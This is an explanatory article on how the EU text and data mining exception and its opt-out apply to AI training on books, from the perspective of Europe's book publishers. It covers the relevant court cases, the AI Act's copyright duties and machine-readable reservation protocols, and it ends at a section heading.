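# The Federation of European Publishers on the text and data mining exception and AI training

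## What does Article 4 allow, and who speaks for Europe's book publishers?

The Federation of European Publishers (FEP) is the Brussels umbrella body of Europe's national book publishers' associations. Since 2023 it has taken part in a dispute over Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data, unless the rights holder has objected. Companies that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need enormous quantities of text, including books. Whether they need a publisher's permission depends largely on how one reads Article 4 and its conditions.

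### FEP and its market

The Federation of European Publishers (FEP) represents 31 national associations, whose members publish books, learned journals and educational materials in all formats. *About FEP*, a page on its website, says the federation began under another name on 19 January 1967 and lists the publisher Sonia Draga as president. FEP says it follows European legislation and advises the national associations on copyright. It is a trade association, so the rights in a novel normally belong to the author and the publishing house, and they decide whether to grant a licence or sue.

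European publishers had a net turnover of €24.6 billion in 2025, 1.2% less than the year before, according to FEP figures that Dupuy (2026) reported in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*. FEP put the market at €35.3 billion at the prices readers pay. Net turnover was slightly above its 2007 peak in nominal terms, but about a third lower after inflation. Print brought in 81.6% of the 2025 total, e-books and other digital text 13.1%, and audiobooks 5.3%.

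FEP's *European Book Publishing Statistics* (2025) defines "net turnover" as publishers' income from selling books. This excludes booksellers' margins and publishers' income from selling translation or film rights, so it presumably also excludes payments from AI companies for training licences. The total includes the United Kingdom, one of the largest markets, where the 2019 directive does not apply.

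According to the same survey, publishers had about 14.3 million titles in stock in 2024, some 3.4 million of them in digital form, and brought out roughly 570,000 new titles in 2025. AI developers might want these books because they offer long, connected and edited prose, which is harder to find on the open web. In its press release of 10 March 2026, *Creative sectors need less good sentiments and more enforcement against generative AI*, FEP wrote that US court cases had shown developers to regard books as "the single most important training data", but it did not name any case. Developers plausibly want books, but the claim that they rank books above every other kind of text is stronger, and for now it is FEP's own.

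### Why training involves copying

Language models learn from text collected beforehand. According to *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study question from AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property specialists, developers usually gather data from the internet on a large scale, organise it into structured datasets and then train the system on them. Crawlers, programs that go from page to page and save what they find, do much of the gathering.

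In rough outline, a developer who trains a model on a novel first obtains a file of the book and stores it. Software strips out the formatting and adds the plain text to a dataset with many other works. During training, the software splits the text into short units, converts them to numbers and feeds them through the model, adjusting the model's internal values so that it predicts the next unit slightly better. The stored file is a complete copy of the novel, and the cleaned text usually is too. The computer also makes short-lived copies in memory. Whether the finished model also contains a copy, because it has memorised passages, is a separate question, and Quintais (2025) treats it as one in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*.

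EU law gives authors control over nearly all such copying. Article 2 of *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) grants them the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction, whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. Publishers generally rely on rights they have obtained from their authors. Copying a text in pieces does not necessarily avoid the need for permission. In *Infopaq v DDF* (2009), the European Court of Justice reasoned that the parts of a work share the originality of the whole and enjoy the same protection. The case concerned a process rather like an early version of data collection: scanning newspaper articles, converting them into text files, processing the files electronically, then storing and printing short extracts.

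The 2001 directive exempts some temporary copies. They must be transient or incidental and form an essential part of a technological process. Their sole purpose must be to enable a lawful use or a transmission in a network, and they must have no economic significance of their own. Copies held briefly in a computer's memory may qualify, but a dataset that a developer keeps for months and reuses is much less likely to.

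Some scholars would instead have solved the problem by limiting the reproduction right to uses of a work "as the work", so that it would not cover mining. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, a legal blog post, describes this view and explains that it did not prevail because the EU legislature assumed that legal certainty required an express exception. The European Commission's original draft included an exception for research only. The broader exception, now Article 4, came in during the negotiations.

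### The 2019 directive, clause by clause

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) required member states to write its rules into national law by 7 June 2021, according to European Sources Online's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright and related rights*. A German or Italian court therefore applies its own country's provision and interprets it in the light of the directive.

Article 2(2) defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, and it gives patterns, trends and correlations as examples. The definition applies whether or not the miner has a commercial purpose.

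**Article 3** is the exception for scientific research. Only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may use it, and only for works to which they have lawful access. A research organisation must be not-for-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. Those who qualify must store their copies securely and may keep them for research, including to verify results. Publishers may protect the security of their servers, but they cannot opt out. Article 7(1) makes any contract term contrary to the exception unenforceable. Recital 17 states that member states should not provide compensation because an exception limited to scientific research would do rightholders minimal harm.

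**Article 4** has no such list of beneficiaries. A software company may rely on it as readily as a journalist or a public authority, and for any kind of mining. Three conditions apply instead:

- The person copying must have lawful access to the work.
- They may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires.
- The rightholder must not have expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner".

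People in the debate call this kind of reservation an opt-out. Unless the publisher makes one, the work is open to mining, whereas ordinary copyright rules would require the publisher's permission. Article 7(1) does not mention Article 4, so a contract may also prohibit mining that Article 4 would otherwise permit.

Article 4(3) requires rightsholders to reserve their rights in an "appropriate manner" and gives "machine-readable means" as an example for content publicly available online. Recital 18 is stricter and allows only machine-readable means for such content, including metadata and the terms and conditions of a website or service. Recitals are the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law. They do not bind by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. In other cases, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. The directive prescribes no technical format.

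Both exceptions cover only copying and the extraction of data from databases. Rosati (2024) concludes in *Infringing AI* that neither covers later acts, such as a chatbot reproducing a passage of a novel for its users.

**Article 7(2)** further limits Articles 3 and 4 by applying the three-step test of the 2001 directive. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. For a novel, normal exploitation would include selling copies and licensing translations. A use that fails any step falls outside the exception, even if the person copying has lawful access and the publisher has not reserved its rights.

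The same paragraph covers technical locks, such as the encryption on many e-books. It carries over the rule that if rightholders do not act voluntarily, member states must take measures to ensure that people entitled to an exception receive the means to use it. This does not give those people a general right to break the lock.

### The example of an e-book

Suppose that a publisher sells a novel as an e-book and has not, to begin with, reserved any rights.

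If a university library acquires access to the novel, Article 3 permits researchers to copy it along with several thousand others to study how the vocabulary of fiction has changed. The university needs no separate permission, and a licence term that forbids mining has no effect. It is harder to decide who counts as a research organisation. In September 2024 the District Court of Hamburg accepted that LAION, a non-profit that assembles datasets for machine learning, was one. A photographer had sued LAION for copying one of his pictures, and Quintais reports that the court held that the research exception covered LAION's activities. Commercial developers have used some of LAION's datasets, but a company that then copies works to train its own model still needs its own legal basis.

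Article 4 lets a company that buys the e-book copy the text to measure sentence lengths or follow trends in crime fiction, and the company owes the publisher nothing beyond the price of the book. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 4 also covers training a generative model. Quintais considered it "mostly settled" in January 2025 that the definition of mining covers training, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) took training to be generally permitted in the absence of an opt-out. But a study that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee published in July 2025 concluded that large-scale training far exceeds the exceptions, according to Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul*.

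A smaller uncertainty is whether buying an e-book gives a company lawful access for mining. E-book shops often sell a licence for personal reading, and the directive does not specify whether accepting such terms is enough. The terms might deny the company access for this purpose, or they might amount to a reservation of rights. If they never mention mining, they might do neither.

Once the publisher validly opts out, Article 4 no longer covers new copies, and the company needs a licence or another exception to make them. The university may carry on as before, because Article 4(4) does not affect Article 3. The directive has no express rule on the copies already on the company's servers. The company could argue that it made them lawfully and may keep them for as long as the mining requires. But a new training run normally makes new copies, and on a plain reading the reservation would apply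 to those. Article 4 does not address models that the company trained before the opt-out.

In the last case, someone takes the novel from a pirate site. This is the clearest case, because neither exception applies without lawful access, whether the copier is a company or a university and whether or not the publisher has opted out. Recital 14 counts content "freely available online" as lawfully accessible, and a defendant might cite it. But it would be odd to read those words as covering copies posted in breach of copyright, since the lawful access requirement would then exclude very little. Articles 3 and 4 also contain no special allowance for a developer whose crawler picked up the pirated file unnoticed. It may still be hard to prove where a developer got its copy.

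### Two duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 builds on these rules without changing them. Its recital 105, on the European Commission's *Recital 105* page, restates that using protected content requires the rightholder's authorisation unless a copyright exception applies. Article 53(1) places two duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models, such as large language models, that can perform many different tasks. The wording below comes from the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which follows the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

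Point (c) requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to "identify and comply with" reservations made under Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive, including through state-of-the-art technologies. Point (d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from these two.

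The template appeared in July 2025 together with a code of practice. According to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), providers must use the template, but signing the code is voluntary. A provider that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, the duty to have a copyright policy binds any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place. An American developer therefore cannot avoid it by training in the United States. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the duty does not directly bind organisations that only compile datasets, such as LAION.

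Under recital 108, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108* page, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, but it doesn't check that data work by work. A publisher that believes a developer unlawfully copied a particular novel still has to enforce its rights under ordinary copyright law.

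## Does Article 4 cover the training of generative AI?

The texts FEP published early in the debate treat Article 4 as covering AI training. This may seem surprising for a publishers' body, because if the exception did not cover training, developers would usually need permission to copy books for it, and publishers would not need to opt out. Some scholars and a study for the European Parliament argue that the exception does not cover training. An adviser to the European Court of Justice rejected that argument in November 2026, but the Court has not yet ruled.

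### FEP's position

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act. In a press release that day, *Book publishers welcome the adoption of the AI Act*, FEP complained that developers often used books without rightholders' knowledge or consent, and even obtained them from illegal websites. It welcomed Parliament's emphasis on copyright, "which includes the possibility for rightholders to opt-out" of mining under the 2019 directive, and did not argue that training fell outside the exception. FEP was more worried that publishers could not tell whether a developer had used their books, even if they had opted out, and it thought that a "detailed summary" of the training data would not help them enough. Its president at the time, Ricardo Levi, wanted developers to give access to a detailed list of the books and articles they had used and to disclose where they had collected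 them.

FEP's members adopted a position paper on AI in Paris the next day. According to the federation's summary, *FEP position paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the paper emphasises that AI "is not exempted from copyright rules", particularly when it uses existing works. This is compatible with either view of Article 4, because the exception is a copyright rule and a developer who meets its conditions is complying with copyright.

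FEP was more explicit in an undated note about a webinar, *TDM opt-out protocol*. It had organised the event with AIE, the Italian publishers' association, and EDRLab, which works on e-book technology, to present TDMRep, a machine-readable format for opting out. FEP wrote that the exception and its opt-out were "the only way to legally ensure that publisher content cannot be mined" for AI training, other than for public research. Taken literally, this assumes that Article 4 covers training, because otherwise a publisher that did nothing would have as much legal protection as one that opted out.

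The note can be read less literally, as practical advice, although FEP wrote "the only way", which is much stronger than "the safest way". A publisher that doubts whether Article 4 covers training still has good reason to opt out, because a court may decide that it does. After opting out, the publisher can argue that the exception never applied and, if that fails, that it had reserved its rights anyway.

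In these texts, FEP neither denies nor argues at length that Article 4 covers generative AI. It seems to have accepted this for practical purposes. FEP could later argue for a narrower reading without much inconsistency, since it can encourage publishers to use the available opt-out without conceding every point of law.

### Expression and information

Copyright protects the way an author writes, including the choice and order of words, but not facts or statistics about the text. Mining, as the directive defines it, generates information, and those who think Article 4 does not cover generative training argue that such training takes more than information from a book. A researcher who counts how often crime novels mention poison gets a number, whereas a developer trains a language model to predict the next word in the author's own sentences, and the finished model can write prose of the same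 kind. The July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee likewise describes the exceptions as unsuited to training that draws on the expressive content of works and produces new content from it.

The wording of the directive makes this argument difficult. The definition covers "any" automated technique, and its non-exhaustive list of examples begins with patterns. The tendency of some words to follow others is surely a pattern in the ordinary sense. The Hungarian court that referred *Like Company v Google* to the European Court of Justice similarly described a model built on "the observation and matching of patterns" in its question, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025).

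Excluding any technique that uses expression creates a further problem. Software that counts the word "poison" also has to copy the novelist's sentences before it can search them. If that copying took the technique outside Article 4, the exception would cover hardly any mining of books. It would mainly cover the copying of bare facts, which doesn't need an exception.

However, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court relied on the distinction between copying a passage to analyse it and keeping it. GEMA, the German collecting society for music authors, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and only reflected what they had learned from the training data as a whole.

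The court disagreed. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that their parameters, the numerical values set during training, contained the lyrics in a form users could retrieve. It considered this a reproduction even though the parameters only represent probabilities. The court accepted that the mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing a training dataset. But it did not extend the exception to the memorised lyrics, because keeping them in the model went beyond analysis and interfered with the authors' ability to exploit their work. It also held OpenAI, not the user who typed the request, responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers.

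The judgment therefore leaves Article 4 available for collecting and preparing texts, but a developer who does this lawfully may still infringe copyright if the model memorises the texts. This helps book publishers only to the extent that they can prove memorisation. Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, which makes memorisation more likely. If a little-known novel occurs only once in the training data, no passage may be retrievable from the model, and the Munich court's reasoning would then give the publisher no claim over the model. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

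### What the legislators had in mind

The European Commission proposed the directive in 2016, and the EU adopted it in April 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Critics infer that the legislators cannot have meant to let companies copy books to build systems that generate text. They can add that EU courts interpret exceptions to copyright strictly, as the Court of Justice did in *Infopaq*, a 2009 case about newspaper extracts.

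This is probably right as history, but it is much less clear that it settles what the law means. Legislators often describe an activity in general terms to avoid amending the law for every new technique, and the word "any" in Article 2(2) looks like an example. Recital 18 also lists "the development of new applications or technologies" among the purposes for which public and private bodies use mining. The legislators may not have foreseen chatbots, but they deliberately widened a draft that covered only research, and they intended to cover commercial software development.

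The AI Act of 2024 provides more direct evidence. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and comply with opt-outs, which would be rather odd if Article 4 had nothing to do with training those models.

Critics can reply that a later law on product safety cannot simply widen an earlier exception to copyright. Recital 105 of the Act refers to mining for the "retrieval and analysis" of content, which could describe a developer collecting and filtering texts before training starts. The duty to respect opt-outs would then still have some effect even if Article 4 did not cover the training itself. But this reading is strained, because the same recital refers to mining as part of developing and training models, and nothing in it suggests that the exception stops partway through the process.

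### Competition with books

Another objection accepts that training may be mining but relies on the three-step test. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a legal analysis of the *Like Company* referral, argues that the test is incompatible with applying the exception to generative uses, because training a model whose output can substitute for the original works may harm their normal exploitation. The paper considers substitution relevant to whether an exception can apply, but does not treat it as proof of infringement.

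Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand romance novels, and its customers use the model to generate new ones. None of the new books repeats a passage from the old ones, but readers who buy the new books buy fewer of the old ones. No author could easily show that a particular generated book infringes copyright. The critics think this makes it even more important that the exception not allow the initial copying.

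Those who think Article 4 covers the training of generative AI can reply that copyright has never protected authors against competition in general. A novelist may read a thousand romances and write another, and the earlier authors have no claim unless the novelist copies protected parts of their books. The comparison has limits, because a human reader does not store digital copies of all those books and cannot write as fast as a machine. But those differences concern the amount of competition, and it is not obvious that more competition at some point conflicts with normal exploitation.

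Lost licence fees are a more specific harm. If publishers can sell the right to train on their books, developers who train for free deprive them of that income. Whether this counts as interference with *normal* exploitation is a partly circular question, because selling training licences is normal only if developers generally need them, and whether they need them depends on how far the exception goes. An exception with an opt-out takes less from publishers than an unconditional one would, because a publisher that reserves its rights can refuse to let developers train for free and offer a licence instead. But if developers cannot find the reservation, or ignore it without consequences, the publisher still loses the income.

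### *Like Company v Google*

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the European Court of Justice. The European Copyright Society, an association of independent scholars, noted that many saw it as a potential landmark that could define when EU law permits AI training. It may not do so, because in his *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. He still gave his own answers to them.

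Like Company runs Hungarian websites, one of which reported on a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, its answer included the dimensions of a pool and critics' objections, neither of which appeared in the article, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Like Company sued Google over both the training of Gemini's models and the chatbot's answers. It relied on the right that Article 15 of the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

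**Admissibility.** According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He also reasoned that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so it falls outside the right on which Like Company relied.

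The point about online use would not block a book publisher's claim. The press publishers' right does not cover books, so their publishers sue under ordinary copyright, which is not limited to online use. The lack of evidence could be an obstacle, though. If a publisher cannot show that a developer used its books, a court may treat its questions about training as equally hypothetical. FEP had complained of this difficulty in 2023.

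Szpunar advised the Court to leave training aside but discussed it for completeness. He warned that on hypothetical matters he would "sometimes express a provisional view only" and might refine it in later cases. He concluded that using protected works to train a language model involves reproducing them, which would counter a developer's claim that software merely "reads" a book and needs no exception. He examined the copying before and during training separately from the trained model itself. The outcome of *GEMA v OpenAI* also depended on this distinction.

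**The exception.** Szpunar then considered the wording, context and purpose of the mining exception and concluded that, as a rule, it permits training. This directly answers the arguments about expression and the intentions of the 2019 legislators. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he attached Article 4's own conditions. Developers may not get around technical protection or collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of unauthorised copies), and they must respect valid opt-outs.

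Szpunar pointed to the summary of training data required by the AI Act as a way for rightholders to check whether a developer has respected their opt-out. FEP had already called such a summary inadequate in 2023, so its members would have reason to be dissatisfied with the opinion even if they accepted everything Szpunar wrote about the scope of Article 4.

Szpunar found that the three-step test did not call for a different interpretation. In his view, training is a special case, does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the works, and does not unreasonably prejudice the rightholders. He concluded this despite accepting some of the publishers' main factual claims. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, reports that Szpunar recognised an existing market for training licences and accepted that free training would reduce licensing revenue.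 But Szpunar also noted that copyright does not protect against competition as such and that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs.

High transaction costs are not an entirely convincing reason to let developers copy for free, because they could equally justify a fixed tariff or collective licensing, in which one organisation grants permission for many works at once. Szpunar himself observed that a tariff may be preferable to individual deals when these costs are high. Schrepel also criticises the evidence behind the opinion. He counts 34 points containing claims about markets, 18 of which cite no source. He adds that this does not make them wrong, and several are standard. But a finding that training does not conflict with normal exploitation depends heavily on how training affects book sales and licence fees, and the only statistic he found in those 34 points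 was about web searches that end without a click. A court with better figures for books might weigh the matter differently.

Copyright is territorial, so a European publisher cannot assume that EU law gives it a claim over copies that a developer made on servers in California. Szpunar treated this as a separate question from whether training involves reproduction. It matters greatly in practice to FEP's members because many of the largest developers are American. If those developers do all their copying outside the EU, even a narrow reading of Article 4 may not require them to buy a licence in Europe.

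Szpunar wanted the Court to concentrate on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches web pages while answering a question. According to the Court of Justice, he advised that this can infringe the press publishers' right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or another effective technical barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. This advice does not apply directly to novels, since Szpunar was interpreting a right that only press publishers have, but it shows that he did not think permission to train covered whatever the chatbot later produces.

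Google welcomed the remarks on training. Its spokesperson told AFP that Advocate General Szpunar had recognised that EU law allows developers to train AI models on publicly accessible information (*IA*, 2026). That is slightly too broad, because Szpunar excluded some publicly accessible material, such as a novel on a pirate site.

The judges had begun their deliberations by November 2026, and AFP expected a judgment in about six months. The Court usually follows its Advocates General, but following Szpunar would not necessarily confirm that Article 4 covers training. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they can decide the case without answering them. National courts could then look to Szpunar's provisional view for guidance, but the question would remain open until a rightholder with evidence that a developer had used its works brought another case.

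## How can a publisher opt out, and does the opt-out hold?

If the European Court of Justice accepts Advocate General Szpunar's view that Article 4 covers training, a book publisher that wants to refuse or charge developers will need a valid opt-out. Because the directive prescribes no technical format, rightholders and technology companies have devised quite a few. Courts in Hamburg and Amsterdam have each rejected an opt-out because of how the rightholders expressed it.

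### From robots.txt to terms of use

The oldest format is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. For example, a publisher can write an entry that disallows the whole site for "GPTBot", OpenAI's training crawler. A compliant crawler reads the file first and obeys it, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

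Robots.txt controls whether crawlers visit a site, but not how anyone uses the text afterwards. A publisher can block all crawlers with one entry, but this also blocks search engines, and few publishers want their books to disappear from search results. The alternative is to name every AI crawler, which a publisher can't do for crawlers it doesn't know about.

The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, deals with mining separately. Marangoni, in *The TDMRep Protocol for rights reservation in the context of AI*, describes its two elements. One states whether the publisher reserves its mining rights. The other, called "tdm-policy", points to information about licences, either on an ordinary web page or in a file for software. On a website, the publisher can put the reservation in a single file covering the whole site or chosen folders, in the HTTP header (information that the server sends along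 with each page), or in a tag in the page's HTML code. As a header it takes one line:

`tdm-reservation: 1`

The 1 means the publisher has reserved its rights, and a 0 would mean it has not. A crawler collecting text for a commercial developer should not add the page to a training dataset after reading this line, unless the developer has a licence. If the line arrived with the page, the crawler already has a copy and should discard it. The developer can follow the policy link to find out whether the publisher sells licences. The line applies to every AI operator without naming any, and search engines may still index the page. A university mining under Article 3 may disregard the line.

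Publishers can also put the same reservation inside a book by adding TDMRep to the metadata (descriptive data stored in the file) of PDFs and of EPUB files, the usual format for e-books. They can add it to ONIX, the format they use to send product information to bookshops and distributors. Picture agencies have their own metadata standard, IPTC, which their association, CEPIC, wants the European Commission to recognise as an opt-out.

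Finally, a publisher can use ordinary language in its website's terms of use to forbid automated copying. This costs the publisher almost nothing, and anyone can understand the ban. It is harder for software to process, because the software must find the right page, interpret the sentence and determine, for example, whether a ban on "bots" is meant to prevent mining or only to protect the server from heavy traffic.

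### Opt-outs for a website and for a book

Robots.txt and the website versions of TDMRep apply to a web address. This suits a newspaper, which publishes most of its articles on its own site. A book publisher's site typically has covers, descriptions and perhaps a sample chapter, while the complete novels are on the servers of bookshops and library platforms. The publisher does not control a shop's robots.txt file, and its own file has no effect there.

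A reservation inside the e-book travels with the file, so it matters more for books than for news. Marangoni, who co-chairs the group behind TDMRep, calls it the only opt-out that works both for a location and for an individual file. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, a post on a policy blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, objects that anyone can alter metadata, that web platforms routinely strip it out, and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work.

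The first two objections apply to books too. The reservation is lost unless a developer's software reads the metadata before it extracts the plain text for training. Anyone who later receives the plain text cannot know that the publisher opted out. According to an EU study quoted by Pinsent Masons, works on the open web also frequently circulate without their metadata. Ownership seems a smaller problem for an e-book from an established shop, since the file normally comes from the publisher. Somebody could add a false reservation to an out-of-copyright novel, but a developer that respected it would only need to find another copy.

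Neither method works for a printed book that a developer buys and scans. Recital 18 allows the publisher to opt out such a book by unilateral declaration, so a sentence on the copyright page could be enough.

### FEP and the adoption of TDMRep

A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, released the TDMRep protocol in 2022 and updated it in 2024. According to Marangoni, the Italian publishers' association AIE and EDRLab co-chaired the group, and the Federation of European Publishers (FEP) promoted it, with national publishers' associations involved. FEP dates its webinar on the protocol to 5 June but gives no year. Its mention of the rise of generative AI suggests 2023 or later. FEP called TDMRep "ready to use" and encouraged publishers to adopt it so it might become a de facto standard.

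Marangoni considers this largely achieved. She describes TDMRep as "widely adopted" by European publishers and as established industry practice, and says the group has more than 50 members. Slides the group presented at W3C (2025) list major trade and academic publishers, e-book distributors and newspapers among the adopters.

This list of publishers is fairly good evidence that large publishers use TDMRep, but it comes from TDMRep's own developers and doesn't give the share of publishers or titles covered. Small publishers may be much further behind. To be a de facto standard, TDMRep also needs AI developers whose crawlers read it, and the list cannot show that they do. The slides add that AI providers cannot ignore TDMRep because of the EU's code of practice, but this claim is premature while the Commission is still deciding which protocols to recognise.

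### *Kneschke v LAION*

The most important judgments on the form of an opt-out concern a photograph. In April 2023, Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, found that a dataset from the German non-profit LAION included many of his pictures, and he asked LAION to remove them. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), LAION replied that it held no copies, only a database of links to publicly available images.

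That described the finished dataset, but LAION had copied the images to make it. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which translates a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, explains how. LAION began with an American dataset of image addresses and descriptions. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the images and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It filtered out the poor matches and put the addresses and descriptions of the rest into a new dataset of 5.85 billion pairs, without the images.

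One of the images LAION downloaded was a preview of a Kneschke photograph on the website of Bigstock, a picture agency. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued over the copy LAION made for its check, not over the training of any model.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION on 27 September 2024. LAION had argued that its download was a temporary copy, that it was permissible mining, and that Kneschke had impliedly consented, according to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*. The court rejected the temporary-copy defence, as Pukas and Nordemann explain in *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way* (2024), but accepted that the exception for scientific research applied. It considered LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset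 away, regardless of whether others used it commercially, according to Pesch's English translation in *The case of LAION* (2025).

Rightholders cannot opt out of the research exception, so Bigstock's terms did not affect the result. The court still discussed them at length and hinted that a reservation in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. D Young & Co's *Robert Kneschke v LAION eV* classifies this as an obiter dictum, a remark the decision did not depend on, and a lawyer quoted by Law360 said it "did not form part of the judgment". Publishers had reason to like the remark, since it might have validated terms of use they had posted years earlier.

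The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It agreed that the research exception applied, but CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* emphasises that the court also relied on the general exception, the German version of Article 4. The court reasoned that checking whether a description fits a picture generates information and is therefore mining. It did not need to decide whether training a generative model is also mining.

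This time the opt-out mattered. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025), the court thought that a photographer could benefit from a reservation made by his agency. Authors whose publishers opt out on their behalf might make the same argument. But Kneschke had not shown that Bigstock's clause was machine-readable in the second half of 2021. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* notes that the clause appeared in the site's source code as well as in its terms, so software could read the text, but the court wanted a reservation that software could also act on.

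The ruling on the opt-out was one of two independent grounds for the decision, which gives it more authority than the Regional Court's remark. It still formally binds only the parties, and it concerns the technology of 2021. A publisher suing over a copy made in 2026 could argue that language models can now reliably interpret a sentence forbidding mining. A company that sells such a model would find this awkward to deny. It might reply that interpreting the terms of millions of websites is expensive and produces errors. For example, a model could misread Bigstock's clause, which banned bots without mentioning mining.

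The appeal court allowed Kneschke to go to the Federal Court of Justice, heise online's *AI Training* reported. At the hearing on 3 September 2026, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and stressed that the case concerned only the creation of the dataset. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not been mining at all, because it compared only one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. Koch said the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the European Court of Justice.

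Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the Federal Court's decision. The decision may not resolve the question of opt-outs for publishers, because if the court agrees that the research exception protects LAION, it can dismiss the case without deciding what "machine-readable" means. A commercial developer could not normally use that exception.

### *DPG Media v HowardsHome*

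The Amsterdam District Court ruled on a different defect in an opt-out in October 2024. In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, Dutch news publishers sued a media-monitoring company that collected their articles. The publishers had used robots.txt, which software can act on, but their entries excluded only certain AI crawlers, such as GPTBot. The court held that this was not a valid reservation against HowardsHome.

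Bigstock's clause applied to everyone, but software could not read it. The Dutch publishers' entries were machine-readable but named the wrong crawlers. A TDMRep reservation should avoid both problems, since software can read it and it names no crawler. The court in *Kneschke* could not test this because LAION downloaded the photograph the year before TDMRep came out.

### The Commission's list of protocols

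The European Commission wants to reduce the uncertainty with a list of opt-out protocols that developers must respect. Measure 1.3 of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models commits signatories to following robots.txt. They must also follow other machine-readable protocols that standards organisations have adopted, or that are technically workable, widely used and "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions. TDMRep would probably have to qualify as generally agreed, because it comes from a W3C community group, whose publications are not formal W3C standards.

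The Commission extended its consultation on candidates for the list by two weeks, to 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. Open Future (2026), a think tank that supports open access to knowledge, says the list will combine the responses with a 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office. The Commission plans to review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

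CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation examined seven protocols and found strong disagreement. Rightholders and technology companies met at a workshop on 2 June 2026, and the Commission published a summary within about a week, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by a technology trade association, wrote that disagreement at the workshop led the Commission to delay a second one. It also complained that the Commission had excluded such associations. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed standard as a problem, and the Commission does not appear to have published its list since.

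Being on the list would help TDMRep a good deal, because signatories could no longer dismiss it as one publishers' project among many. But a protocol left off the list would keep some legal effect, because the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs extends beyond the protocols the Commission has approved.

### Are the signals too hard to follow?

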